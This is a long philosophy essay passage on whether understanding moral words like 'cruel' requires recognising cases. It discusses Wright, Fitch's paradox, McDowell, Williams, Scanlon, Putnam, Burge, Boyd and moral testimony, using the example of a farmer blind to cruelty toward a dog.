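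To serve as truth, superassertibility has to satisfy certain platitudes about truth. It seems to satisfy the platitudes that truth is not the same as justification, that it does not come in degrees, and that a claim that is ever true is always true. The hardest platitude to satisfy is that "She was cruel" is true if and only if she was cruel. If we replace "true" with "superassertible", this could fail in two ways. She might have been cruel although no justification for saying so would last, or the justification might last for ever although she was not cruel. Both failures require a moral fact that nobody could discover even in principle. If there are no such facts, as the comparison with comedy suggests, then superassertibility and truth coincide in ethics. Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) gives the detailed argument.

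A realist can accept that truth and superassertibility coincide and still say that a claim is superassertible because it is true. To resist this, Wright asks what moral facts explain. Ice on a pond explains why somebody believes that the pond is frozen, but it also explains why the goldfish cluster at the bottom, why a skater falls, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. A fact about someone's obligation seems to explain things other than beliefs only when somebody appreciates the obligation. Cruelty may be a harder case for Wright. If Hobbs's dog cowers whenever it sees a stick, we naturally say that it cowers because he was cruel to it, and the dog presumably has no moral beliefs. Wright could reply that the pain explains the cowering and the cruelty adds nothing. That sounds right for the evaluative part of "cruel", but it is less obvious that we can separate that part from the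 rest.

Superassertibility also depends on which standards of justification count. Wright leaves open whether moral standards improve and converge or belong to a particular culture or period. If they are local, a claim could be permanently justified by one culture's standards but not by another's.

### Fitch's result

In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published an alarming consequence of the claim that every truth is knowable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*, W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it in 1976, and it came to be regarded as a refutation of the view that all truths are verifiable.

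Suppose that Agnes burned every letter that arrived for her sister. She told herself that she was protecting her, and never thought of it as cruel. The sister never knew that there were any letters, and both women are dead. Let *p* be "Agnes was cruel to her sister". Write K*p* for "somebody at some time knows that *p*", ◊ for "it is possible that", and ¬ for "not". The principle that every truth is knowable then says that if *p*, then ◊K*p*. The derivation runs as follows:

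1. Suppose that Agnes was cruel and nobody ever knows it: *p* and ¬K*p*.
2. If every truth is knowable, it is possible for somebody to know this: ◊K(*p* and ¬K*p*).
3. Anyone who knew it would know both parts, so K*p* and K¬K*p*.
4. People can only know what is true, so K¬K*p* implies ¬K*p*.
5. But K*p* and ¬K*p* contradict each other. It is therefore impossible for anyone to know what we supposed in step 1, which contradicts step 2.
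6. So, if every truth is knowable, the supposition in step 1 is false. If Agnes was cruel, somebody at some time knows it.

The same argument applies to any other sentence. If every truth is knowable, then every truth is known by somebody at some time, and there has never been an act of cruelty that everyone failed to notice. This is absurd, because Agnes's story seems perfectly possible. The story doesn't even require a moral quality that human beings could not recognise, since any decent person who had found her burning the letters would have recognised it.

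A defender of the recognitional account can reply by limiting the principle to plain moral claims such as "Agnes was cruel to her sister", which excludes "Agnes was cruel to her sister and nobody ever knows it". The longer sentence is unknowable because anyone who discovered that its first half was true would make its second half false. The comparison with comedy was about whether a careful thinker could fail to recognise cruelty itself, and did not imply that such sentences are knowable.

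Restrictions of this kind are a common response to Fitch, but *Restriction strategies for knowability* argues that they cannot resolve the paradox. One worry is that they are arbitrary, with nothing in their favour except that they avoid the contradiction. In ethics there is some independent reason for the restriction, since Wright already holds that truth may consist in different things for different kinds of statement. He could say that the first half of the sentence about Agnes is true because it is superassertible, that the second is true because of what people did or did not know, and that the whole is true because both halves are. This does not require that anyone could know the whole.

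Even so, the restriction may not deal with every case. *Self-Effacing Reasons and Epistemic Constraints* (Carrara and Fassio 2024) discusses facts that are reasons for a person only as long as she doesn't know about them. Suppose Ruth loves surprises and her friends are waiting in her kitchen with a cake. That is a reason for her to go home, but if she finds out, the surprise is spoilt and the reason disappears. She cannot know that she has this reason, although nothing in it mentions her ignorance. Her friends do know it, so the example counts against requiring each person to be able to recognise her own reasons, but not against requiring only that somebody can.

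### How much recognition the arguments support

None of this supports the most demanding requirement, that a competent speaker must get nearly all cases right. A child can learn "cruel" from a few dozen cases and show that she understands it in a few dozen more. Dummett also treated justification as collective. For him, the test was whether "we" can verify a statement, where "we" may include people who are now dead.

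The acquisition and manifestation arguments best support the requirement about central cases. If nobody could ever see that a speaker recognised even the plainest cruelty, it would be hard to say how she had learnt the word or how she showed that she understood it. McDowell's reply does not remove this difficulty, because he too starts from cases in which the learner recognises what is in front of her. But the difficulty would go away if she learnt "cruel" from a definition, as most people learn "water tank", because she would then have to recognise only the things the definition mentions, such as suffering. Fodor would also object earlier in the argument, since he does not accept that a word's meaning depends on its use.

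Wright's comparison with comedy supports the weaker requirement that people be able to recognise cases in principle. But it limits which moral truths there can be, not what each speaker must be able to do. A man with no sense of humour can know what "funny" means and laugh when other people laugh. There are no undetectable jokes as long as somebody could get each one, and that may not require a single person who could get them all. Hunt, in *Unscrutable Morality*, asks whether any one individual could know every moral truth. If recognising some of these truths takes a particular emotional sensibility, different truths may be recognisable only by different people, whose sensibilities no one person could combine.

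The farmer can recognise cruelty to people and knows when to revise that judgement. If he saw the woman on the beach, he would call her cruel, and he would take it back when he saw the hook. His neighbours can do the same for animals. They would withdraw "cruel" if they learnt that Hobbs had been trying to get the dog's teeth out of a child's arm. The farmer doesn't call Hobbs cruel, and as far as we know, no further fact about the dog would lead him to. Wright says that someone who understands only some of the grounds for asserting and denying a sentence does not fully understand what it states. If patient explanation would change the farmer's mind, a defender of the in-principle requirement could still say that he understands the word and has made a mistake. Otherwise, on the recognitional account, he understands "The father was cruel to his son" as well as anyone in the village, but understands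 "Hobbs was cruel to the dog" only in part.

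## Whether applying a moral word takes a shared moral outlook

Dummett's arguments are about how speakers respond to evidence, and they leave out what speakers care about. McDowell thinks that what speakers care about matters a great deal with moral words. To keep applying "cruel" to new cases as competent speakers do, he thinks, a person must share the outlook that makes those cases seem alike to those speakers, or at least be able to imagine it.

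This is also a claim about recognition, but of a different kind from Dummett's. McDowell rejects Dummett's restriction on truth-conditions, so he can say that an act was cruel even if nobody who saw it could tell. He is interested in who can tell. Suppose two people watch a man tease his deaf brother by moving his lips without making a sound. Both know that the brother is deaf and can see that he is upset. One of them thinks the teasing is cruel, and the other doesn't understand why anyone would object to it. Dummett's arguments give us no particular reason to expect this difference. McDowell thinks the second person may lack something that no amount of further evidence, neutrally described, would supply.

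### Kindness without rules

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts from the example of a kind person. She can tell when a situation calls for kindness, reliably enough for us to call this knowledge. McDowell compares her ability to a perceptual capacity. She doesn't need the word "kind", or even the concept. She may simply think that visiting a sick neighbour is the thing to do, and other people may call it kind.

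A person could not reliably tell what kindness requires without also being able to recognise when people's rights matter. A kind person attends to people's feelings, but sometimes what upsets one person is something another has a right to, and then the right may matter more. If she can't tell when it does, she is only soft-hearted. The same seems true of "cruel". Whether it was cruel to read a will aloud in front of the disinherited son may depend on whether he had a right to hear it.

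McDowell does not think a person could write down what she knows as a set of rules. However carefully she drew them up, following them mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

Many philosophers resist this because they assume that anyone who uses a word consistently must be following a formula, even if she can't state it. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil who has learnt to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. He thinks he is still doing the same thing. His answers up to 1000 fitted both our understanding of the instruction and his, and after any finite run of correct answers a pupil could still diverge in this way.

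McDowell thinks we are entitled to our confidence that the pupils will write 1002. Quoting the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he says this confidence rests on our "sharing routes of interest and feeling", which includes agreeing about what is similar to what and about what is outrageous. He denies that it rests on a formula operating mechanically in each pupil's head. If arithmetic depends on this kind of agreement, it is hardly an objection to moral words that they do too. McDowell admits that mathematics differs from ethics in one important way, since it has no hard cases. In ethics people share these reactions only partly, and arguments sometimes end with one person saying "But don't you see?"

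### Why an outsider would go wrong

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell discusses the idea that using an evaluative word involves noticing some neutral feature of a thing and having an attitude towards it. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell's targets are R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. Both thought that every evaluative word has a matching classification in neutral terms, although only Hare made this classification part of the word's meaning. If they were right, somebody could learn which acts are cruel without having any view about what is bad in them.

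McDowell's argument against this goes roughly as follows:

1. If one act is cruel and another is not, they must also differ in some non-evaluative way, for example in what the people involved did, felt or knew.
2. It does not follow that all cruel acts share a non-evaluative feature that other acts lack. There may be no way to sort the cruel acts from the rest except by using the idea of cruelty.
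3. To apply "cruel" correctly to new acts, a speaker has to pick up on what they have in common with the old ones.
4. If they have nothing non-evaluative in common, she can do this only by seeing, or imagining, what is cruel about them.
5. So an outsider who has learnt only a non-evaluative pattern from the old acts will go wrong on new ones.

Philosophers call cruel acts "shapeless" if they share no non-evaluative feature that sets them apart from other acts. The label comes from Simon Blackburn, one of McDowell's critics.

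Suppose that Ida, a visitor to the farmer's village, doesn't care about suffering one way or the other. She wants to learn how the villagers use "cruel", so she writes down neutral descriptions of five acts and asks about each in turn:

1. Some boys throw stones at a beggar and laugh when he runs. The villagers say this is cruel.
2. A nurse peels the dressing off a burn while the patient cries out. They say it is not cruel.
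3. A bridegroom's friends throw him into a cold river and laugh as he yells. They say it is not cruel, and so does he.
4. A warder tells a prisoner every morning that his pardon has come, and then that it hasn't. He is bored and gets no pleasure from it. They say it is cruel.
5. A woman tells her fiancé, as gently as she can, that she doesn't love him and won't marry him. He is miserable for a year. They say it is not cruel.

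After the first two acts, Ida guesses that "cruel" means "hurting someone and enjoying it". This gives the wrong answer about both the bridegroom and the warder. She then tries "causing suffering that the sufferer neither goes along with nor benefits from". That fits the first four acts, but it implies that the woman is cruel to her fiancé.

Ida could add "unless there is a good reason for it". This would deal with the fiancé, but "good reason" is not a neutral description. The boys had a reason too, since they were bored and stoning the beggar amused them. To use her new rule, Ida has to judge that their reason was bad, which is the kind of judgement she was trying to avoid. "Needless" has the same problem, because she would have to judge which needs count.

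Five example acts and two failed guesses at a rule do not prove that no neutral rule would work. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen points out that McDowell claims only to be removing a prejudice in favour of such rules, and that a positive argument against them is hard to find. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, evaluative terms are shapeless, and he replies that it is just as open to us that they are not. Cruel acts would still have a shape even if the pattern were too complicated for anyone to put into words.

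Väyrynen also distinguishes two meanings of shapelessness. It could mean that no neutral classification is part of the meaning of "cruel", or that no neutral classification matches the word's extension, not even one that we could discover only by doing ethics. The second claim is much stronger. If all and only good things increase utility, for example, then good things have a neutral shape, even if, as Silk would say, this is not part of what "good" means.

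The first claim alone is a problem for Ida. If the meaning of "cruel" does not supply a neutral rule, she can't get one by asking the villagers what the word means. To work one out herself, she would need to know which of their verdicts were right.

Philosophers often use the outsider's difficulty to argue that nobody can analyse a thick concept into a neutral part and an evaluative part. Roberts thinks this goes too far, and compares three analyses, which we can adapt to "cruel":

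- An act is cruel if and only if it has a certain neutral feature and is bad because of it, where anything else with that feature would be bad too. The neutral feature then picks out all the cruel acts by itself, so Ida could learn to use the word by looking for it. The argument counts against this analysis, which is roughly Hare's.
- An act is cruel if and only if it has the neutral feature and is bad because of it, but whether the feature makes an act bad depends on the context in a way that no rules capture. Ida would then have to judge badness for herself.
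- An act is cruel if and only if it is bad because of some neutral features of a general kind, such as having to do with suffering, and the word's meaning does not specify which ones. There may be a complete list of them, but Ida is unlikely to find it unless she makes evaluations.

The last two analyses are not refuted, because they also imply that Ida would probably go wrong. Blackburn defends something like the second with the example of people who have a contemptuous word for fat people but may not use it of the tenor Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him too much. An outsider who knew only what everyone weighed would wrongly apply the word to him. One can therefore accept that Ida needs to grasp the villagers' evaluations and still think that "cruel" has separable parts.

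### The reply that there must be a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that a learner who has only finitely many examples must be picking up some pattern. A child hears people use "cruel" of a few dozen acts. She then applies it to new acts and mostly agrees with everyone else. If the acts had nothing in common, it would be very hard to explain how she does this. The objection also applies to machines that learn from examples, because it does not depend on the learner being human.

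McDowell can agree that there is a pattern, since the acts are all cruel, and say that it may be visible only from within the outlook. The child can notice it because she already minds when people hurt her, laugh at her or shut her out, and because the adults who correct her also mind these things.

*Virtue and Reason* long predates this objection but contains the beginnings of an answer. McDowell agrees that pupils need remarkably little teaching. We show a pupil what to do in a few instances, talk a little about why, and he goes on to new ones. But it would be no less remarkable if he had worked out a universal formula from those few instances, especially as none of his teachers could state it. McDowell finds it easier to believe that such teaching can change which situations strike the pupil as similar, given the human nature he shares with his teachers.

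Two surfaces, for example, can look the same shade of red while reflecting light quite differently. A child with normal sight learns "red" from a few samples, but a colour-blind physicist would need a great many measurements to predict what the child would call red. The child sees the similarity because of the kind of eyes she has, not because she has found a simpler physical formula.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could take this example as support. Something about the light must trigger the child's response, so there is a physical pattern in what she calls red, however messy it is. They could say the same of "cruel", since she learns that word with the same finite, physical brain. McDowell need not deny that some physiological mechanism is at work, but he thinks describing it would leave something out. When we expect people to continue a series, he thinks, we expect more than the right numbers.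 He imagines a pupil who correctly writes 1002 and 1004 but feels that habit has taken over and that he is no longer going on in the same way.

The objection gives reason to think there is some neutral pattern in what people call cruel. But that pattern would include their mistakes, so it might not match the acts that really are cruel. It might also be far too complicated for Ida to learn from watching. In that case, she would still go wrong on new cases even if cruel acts are not strictly shapeless, and she would do better to find out what the villagers care about.

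### Williams's observer

Someone can find this out without coming to mind it themselves. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams describes an observer who learns to follow a community's use of a thick concept, and to predict it in new cases, without sharing the community's values. An anthropologist who believes in no god might learn in this way which acts a devout village will call blasphemous. Williams adds that such an observer must grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination. She can't do as Ida does and treat the word as an odd way of sorting neutral facts.

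McDowell allows for such a person in a footnote. He says that someone can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking she doesn't share, if it is close enough to one she has. The anthropologist may hold nothing sacred, but she knows what it is like to see someone deface a photograph of her dead mother. So McDowell and Williams both require less than a shared outlook, but neither says how much affinity is enough.

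The observer's case also shows that someone can understand a thick term without being willing to use it. Williams compares this to school slang that only pupils may use. An outsider can know which place a nickname refers to without being in a position to call it that. Similarly, the anthropologist can tell you that the villagers will call a joke blasphemous, but she won't call it that herself unless she is quoting them. If competence consisted in sincerely making the right verdicts, she would have none. That seems wrong, because she may know the boundaries of the word better than some of the villagers do.

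Williams thinks that people who use a thick concept with confidence can have ethical knowledge. He also thinks that they can lose this knowledge by reflecting on why they use the concept, if they then find that they can no longer use it (Pryor 2009, *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*). The villagers might come to see their talk of blasphemy as a way of protecting the priest from criticism. They would still remember what the word applied to, and would be in much the same position as the anthropologist.

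### Scanlon's doubts about thickness

Williams describes thick concepts as "world-guided", because how the world is determines whether they apply, and "action-guiding", because they often give people reasons to act. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, doubts that being world-guided is what sets them apart. If being world-guided means having a lot of empirical content, thick and thin concepts differ only in degree, and ethical theories that are supposed to deal in thin concepts also rely on concepts with plenty of empirical content, such as consent and privacy. And if a person needs a concept's evaluative point to see where it applies, the world guides her use of it only once she has adopted or imagined that point. To show that her verdicts are objective, we would then have to show that the evaluations behind them are objective too.

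McDowell's comparison of values with colours is partly an answer to worries of this kind. Birondo (2006) explains in *Moral Realism without Values* that the comparison relies on two ideas of objectivity. On the stricter one, a property is objective only if we can understand it without mentioning anyone's responses. Redness fails this test, because to be red is to be something that would look red in certain circumstances. On the weaker one, a property need only exist independently of any particular experience of it. A tomato is still red in a dark cupboard, and the warder's game with the prisoner can be cruel even though it doesn't strike the warder that way.

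This explains how a verdict can be mistaken even though cruelty is connected to human feeling. It helps less when two communities feel differently. Scanlon mentions concepts that presuppose racist views. Racists may easily agree on how to apply such a concept to people they have never met, and an observer could learn to predict how they would apply it. Their agreement doesn't show that they have noticed anything others ought to notice. To show that, we would need reasons for using the concept at all.

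Scanlon suggests that a term is thick because its evaluative point is rich, and that its greater empirical content follows from this. "Betrayal" is thick because it involves a set of ideas about trust and loyalty, while "wrong" involves much less. If so, Ida has trouble with "cruel" because she is missing the evaluative point that explains why the facts about it matter to the villagers, not because she has too few facts.

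### Whether the argument extends to "wrong"

McDowell did not limit his argument to thick terms. Roberts notes that McDowell never distinguishes thick from thin terms in his 1981 paper, and that the passages from Mackie he had in mind concern thin ones. The kind person in *Virtue and Reason* may think only that something is "the thing to do", which is about as thin as a description gets. Ida would presumably do even worse with "wrong" than with "cruel", because the villagers apply "wrong" to lies, thefts and broken promises as well as to cruelties.

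But people with very different outlooks, such as a utilitarian and Silk's believer in self-perfection, use "wrong" and seem to understand each other. If understanding "wrong" required one particular outlook, at most one of them would understand it. A more modest version of the point about "cruel" does apply to "wrong", since one has to grasp the utilitarian's outlook to predict which new acts she will call wrong. But one may only need to know that she is condemning an act on moral grounds to understand her when she calls it wrong.

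Even this may involve some shared outlook. Scanlon thinks that much of our talk about right and wrong is unified, both in how we reach moral conclusions and in their authority over us. On his view, someone who concludes that an act is wrong recognises a particular kind of reason against it. Williams doubts that people in different cultures share any such specifically moral sense. If Scanlon is right, a person who could not even imagine having reasons of this kind would not understand "wrong", no matter what list of wrong acts she had memorised.

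Predicting other people's verdicts is also different from getting the answer right. If utilitarianism is true, Ida could in principle apply "wrong" correctly by calculating consequences she doesn't care about. She would disagree with most of the villagers, who are not utilitarians, and they might well conclude that she didn't know what the word meant.

### What the farmer fails to see

The farmer is much better placed than Ida. He shares his neighbours' outlook about people, and he would get all five of her cases right without a rule. With animals he is in some ways worse off than Williams's observer, because he cannot see why anyone would call the beating cruel. An anthropologist who cared nothing for dogs, but could imagine caring, would know why the neighbours call it that.

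McDowell holds that one person can apply a concept correctly and another incorrectly even when no formula settles the matter. He therefore rejects the argument that the man's dispute with his neighbours can't be genuine. On that argument, if a formula settles when "cruel" applies, a man who rejects it is using a different concept, and if there is no formula, nobody is right about the dog and people simply have to decide what to say. Both options assume that only a formula could make one person's use of a concept correct and another's incorrect. Without one, the neighbours may still be right that the man is failing to see the cruelty, even if they have nothing left to say except "You simply aren't seeing it".

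They probably have more to say than that. McDowell thinks that a skilful description of a case, or a reminder of the concept's point, can bring someone to see the case differently. They could ask the farmer to watch how the dog flattens itself when Hobbs picks up the stick, and ask whether it reminds him of the stammering boy when his father comes in. If he then sees what they see, he will be extending concerns he already has. Giving him the rule "hurting animals counts too" would not be enough. With only that rule, he would call the vet cruel, and he would see nothing cruel in keeping a parrot alone in a dark shed, where nobody hurts it.

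On McDowell's account, then, the farmer is mistaken about the dog. He shares enough of the outlook behind "cruel" to mean what his neighbours mean by it, but too little to apply it correctly to animals. A man who was also blind to the suffering of strangers, or of children, would at some point no longer be misapplying the word and would be like Ida instead. McDowell doesn't say how much of the outlook a speaker must share, so his account doesn't settle where that point is.

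## Meaning fixed by the world and the linguistic community

The farmer can't see that the beating was cruel, but his neighbours can. Externalists about meaning think the neighbours' ability may still affect what he means, so he may mean cruelty by "cruel" even if he overlooks much of it.

### Elms and water

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. He knows only that each is a common deciduous tree. If he points to a beech and says "That's an elm", he is wrong, because "elm" applies only to elms whether he or a botanist uses it. His idea of an elm is exactly the same as his idea of a beech, so his ideas can't explain why the two words apply to different trees.

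Putnam explains this by saying that speakers divide the work of using a language. Many people buy, sell and wear gold, but only a few can test whether a ring is really gold, and the rest rely on them in cases of doubt. The community as a whole therefore has a way of recognising gold that most of its members lack. Putnam compares many words to steamships, which need a crew, and thinks philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone.

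Putnam can't tell elms from beeches, but he holds that a speaker must know the stereotype that goes with a word, meaning a standard idea of what a typical example is like. There isn't much point in talking about tigers with a man who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but the stereotype of an elm is too thin to distinguish elms from beeches. Putnam imagines a tribe with stricter standards, whose members say that anyone who can't recognise an elm doesn't know what their word for it means. So the recognition that a competent speaker needs varies with the word and with what the community expects.

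Sometimes there are no experts to rely on. Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and seas is not H2O but a compound he calls XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. An Englishman and his duplicate on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Putnam argues that the Englishman's word was nevertheless true only of H2O, and his duplicate's only of XYZ.

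His reason is that we can explain "water" by pointing to some and meaning whatever is the same liquid as that. Scientists may take a long time to find out whether another sample is the same liquid. The Englishman could recognise water well enough for daily life, and tell it from gin. But if someone had handed him a glass of XYZ, he would have called it water. He would have been wrong, because his word applied to H2O and not to XYZ, but nobody alive could have corrected him, since nobody could yet tell the two apart.

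### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge's best-known example, from "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), is about a man who has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that he has it in his ankles, and then comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up his belief and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

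Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. When this man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he may well be right. According to course notes from MIT, Burge holds that he lacks some, and probably all, of the thoughts that we would report using our word "arthritis". So the two men think different things, although their situations differ only in how other people speak. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays, treats this as a correction to Putnam, who had said that meanings are not in the head. The two men's thoughts are in their heads, but which thoughts they are depends partly on things outside.

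The patient is better at recognising arthritis than Putnam is at recognising elms, since he is right that he has it in his ankles. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, criticises Burge's argument but, much like Burge, describes the patient as having a less than perfect grasp of the concept. The patient gets ordinary cases right but misses a boundary that every doctor knows. He would fail a requirement to get nearly all cases right, but would probably meet one that covers only central cases.

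The patient treats the doctor's correction as information about his illness. This is fairly good evidence against the possible reply that he has his own concept, which covers thighs as well as joints, and that what he told the doctor was true in that sense. If he had such a concept, he could have answered that this was what *he* called arthritis, and it is hard to see why he should change his mind. The evidence is not decisive, because people also adopt an expert's vocabulary out of politeness.

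### How "good" could refer to a natural property

Putnam's and Burge's examples are of trees, liquids and diseases. Richard Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, extends this kind of theory to "good". His account of reference is roughly this:

> A word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property.

In typical cases, people can recognise easy examples of the property fairly accurately, and this ability governs how they use the word. They also pass on roughly true beliefs about the property and defer to people who know more about it. The property then helps to cause what they say about it, so Boyd says that it regulates their use of the word.

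*Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) also describes a simpler causal theory, on which "right" refers to whatever property people first gave that name, provided that each later speaker meant to refer to what the previous one did. Boyd's theory instead requires continuing contact with the property, and doesn't depend on an original naming that nobody remembers.

Boyd thinks "good" refers to a group of things that satisfy important human needs, such as health, friendship, control over one's own life, and the chance to make and enjoy art. These tend to support one another, at least in moderation, and customs and institutions such as mutual respect and democracy help hold them together. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these things or helps keep them together.

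We can illustrate the mechanism with a prison:

1. The governor keeps every prisoner alone in a cell. He thinks God wants them to reflect on their sins, and says that solitude is good for them.
2. The prisoners need company, whatever the governor thinks. After a year some of them have stopped speaking, and others have started hurting themselves.
3. The warders notice. Misery of this kind is easy to recognise, especially for someone who can imagine being in the cell.
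4. They tell the prison doctor, who agrees with them. The next governor says that solitude is bad for prisoners, and new warders learn this as part of the job.

What people in the prison say about the good is now closer to the truth about human needs, and the prisoners' needs helped to cause the change. Nobody had to define "good", and the second governor may believe as firmly as the first that God decides what is good. Boyd's account requires a general tendency toward such corrections, though not a correction every time.

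Sympathy is important at the third step. Boyd thinks normal people find out how well others are doing largely by imagining themselves in their place, and that doing this usually makes them care about those people. A person who doesn't care about others is therefore likely to be bad at telling what harms them. But Boyd allows for exceptions, such as a con artist who works out what people feel from a theory of psychology. McDowell would expect the con artist to go wrong sooner or later unless he could imagine the outlook of the people he was studying. Boyd thinks sympathy is just the usual way humans detect a property that one could in principle detect without it.

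### How a community can be wrong for centuries

Most people in history have probably believed that morality depends on the will of God. If Boyd's account of goodness is correct, they were badly wrong about what goodness is. He compares them to biologists before Darwin, nearly all of whom attributed the features of plants and animals to God's design. Those biologists still learnt a great deal about anatomy, and their word "species" referred to much the same thing as it did after Darwin. Similarly, people who traced goodness to God could see that hunger and loneliness were bad and change their minds about what relieved them.

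The divine right of kings is a harder case. In the sixteenth century, talk of this right seems to have followed the interests of kings and aristocrats, regardless of how everyone else fared. Boyd agrees that the doctrine came from those interests, but argues that it was useful to kings only because people also talked of rights in connection with their own needs. If "right" had meant "whatever suits the king", it would have been pointless to tell peasants that the king had a right to rule them.

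This argument assumes that people used the word fairly well in other cases. It allows a community to be wrong for centuries about what goodness is, and about whole institutions. Boyd thinks, for example, that people could see how peculiar slavery was only after they had learnt from the first experiments with democracy. But a community could hardly be wrong about nearly every plain case as well, because then nothing would make what it said tend towards the truth. Boyd doesn't say how strong this tendency has to be, or how long it may take. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, points out that Boyd's view also allows people to be mistaken about what their own moral practice achieves and how.

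Boyd admits that his defence depends on optimistic claims about human beings. If friendship, independence and the other goods often undermined each other, there might be no single group for the word to refer to. Critics also doubt that causal theories suit moral words at all. Väyrynen discusses their best-known objection in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*.

### Deferring about right and wrong

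A man can reasonably take a botanist's word that the tree in his garden is an elm. It would be much odder for him to leave his wife because a professor of ethics told him he should. This difference makes it harder for externalists to extend Putnam's account of "elm" to moral words, since his account depends on our relying on people who know more.

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, keeps most of the comparison with words like "water". He thinks "good" refers to whatever kind of thing has regulated our use of it, but that the best moral theory, not science, determines which things belong to the same kind. If all the water we had ever come across was liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, it would not follow that "water" meant "liquid at 60 degrees", because that similarity does not matter in chemistry. Likewise, if everything that had led us to call things good turned out to be pleasant,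 it would not follow that "good" referred to pleasure. We would first need a moral reason to think that pleasure is what makes things good.

Sayre-McCord accepts that people defer to each other less about morality than about science, but he thinks this is a difference of degree that reflects how willing they are to treat others as more expert than themselves. They still let something beyond their present opinions determine what they are talking about. When someone changes her mind about justice after hearing a good argument, she usually thinks she has learnt something about justice, not that she has started talking about something else.

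The difficulty is that nobody yet has the best moral theory for us to consult, whereas we can ask a botanist about an elm. Sayre-McCord also allows that the best theory may not vindicate all our moral words. Jeremy Bentham called talk of rights "nonsense upon stilts". If he was correct, "rights" may be like "phlogiston", a word chemists used that turned out to refer to nothing.

Philosophers of moral testimony disagree about whether anything is wrong with taking another person's word on a moral question. Karen Jones defends the practice in "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999). Her example is Peter, who lives in a housing co-operative and helps choose new members. He is bad at noticing sexism and racism in applicants, but some of the women he lives with are good at it. Jones thinks he should trust them even when he can't see what they object to. It would be strange to insist that he rely on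 his own judgement when he knows it is poor.

Alison Hills is more critical in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). In her example, Eleanor believes on the word of a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she can't explain it or work out what follows for similar cases. Hills thinks we should aim for this kind of understanding. The farmer would also lack it if he merely accepted his neighbours' rule that hurting animals counts too.

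Hills is probably right that deference leaves something out, but this is a weaker objection to externalism than it may seem. Eleanor doesn't know why eating meat is wrong, but she does understand the word "wrong". If she didn't, she couldn't have understood her friend. Believing what other people say is also different from using a word in the same sense as they do. Someone might always refuse to accept other people's testimony on moral questions and still mean by "wrong" what everybody else means. In fact, she would have to mean the same thing for her refusals to count as disagreeing with them.

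### Whether anyone still has to recognise cases

For a word like "elm", externalism moves most of the recognition requirement from the speaker to the community. Putnam can't recognise elms, but he relies on people who can. If nobody had ever been able to recognise them, it would be hard to say how "elm" came to apply to elms and not to beeches.

The water example goes further, because in 1750 nobody in the community could tell H2O from XYZ. But people on Earth could still recognise water in ordinary circumstances, and they had to be right often enough for most of what they called "water" to be the same liquid. Boyd likewise expects a community to have fairly accurate ways of recognising the easy cases. Sayre-McCord requires less. He says a community need not apply "justice" reliably, since ignorance and self-interest may distort its judgements, but justice must still help to explain how people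 use the word. He thinks they would not be talking about justice if they called something just only when it conformed to their existing rules, and neither the rules nor anything that conformed to them was even approximately just.

Externalists therefore weaken the recognition requirement and move it from the individual speaker to the community. Somebody has to respond to some real instances of cruelty, but the community may fail to recognise many others, perhaps for a very long time.

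Individual speakers still need some knowledge of their own. "Cruel" seems closer to "tiger" than to "elm", because there are no specialists in cruelty and the villagers expect every adult to recognise plain examples of it. A man who couldn't tell tormenting a prisoner from feeding him would be like the man with the snowball. He might repeat what his neighbours said about cruelty, and we might take his words to be about cruelty, but we wouldn't say that he understood the word. Putnam himself treats what a word applies to and what each speaker has to know as separate problems. Platts, in *Kind Words and Understanding*, complains that Putnam never properly explains what a statement of a word's meaning is for. The complaint matters here because an account of how a person refers to cruelty may not explain what it is for him to understand "cruel".

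### What the farmer means

Burge's patient applies "arthritis" too broadly, and the farmer applies "cruel" too narrowly. Both learnt their word from other people and use it correctly in ordinary cases. However, the patient accepts the doctor's correction immediately, whereas the farmer does not accept correction.

Sayre-McCord discusses someone who refuses to let scientists tell her what water is. The more stubborn she is, the more reason we have to suspect that by "water" she just means any clear, colourless, odourless liquid. But we have to weigh her stubbornness against any other evidence that she means water. There is plenty of evidence that the farmer means by "cruel" what his neighbours mean. He learnt the word from the same people as everyone else in the village, agrees with them about fathers and dentists, and would take the word back if he saw the woman on the beach remove the fish-hook.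 He also has better reason to resist correction than the patient had. A doctor knows more about arthritis than her patients do, but the farmer may not think his neighbours know more about cruelty than he does.

The neighbours could ask what he would say if he learned that everybody else in the country applied the word to animals. If he said they were all wrong about cruelty, he would be disagreeing with them about the same thing. If he said they could use the word that way but he meant something else by it, externalists would have much less reason to give his word the common meaning.

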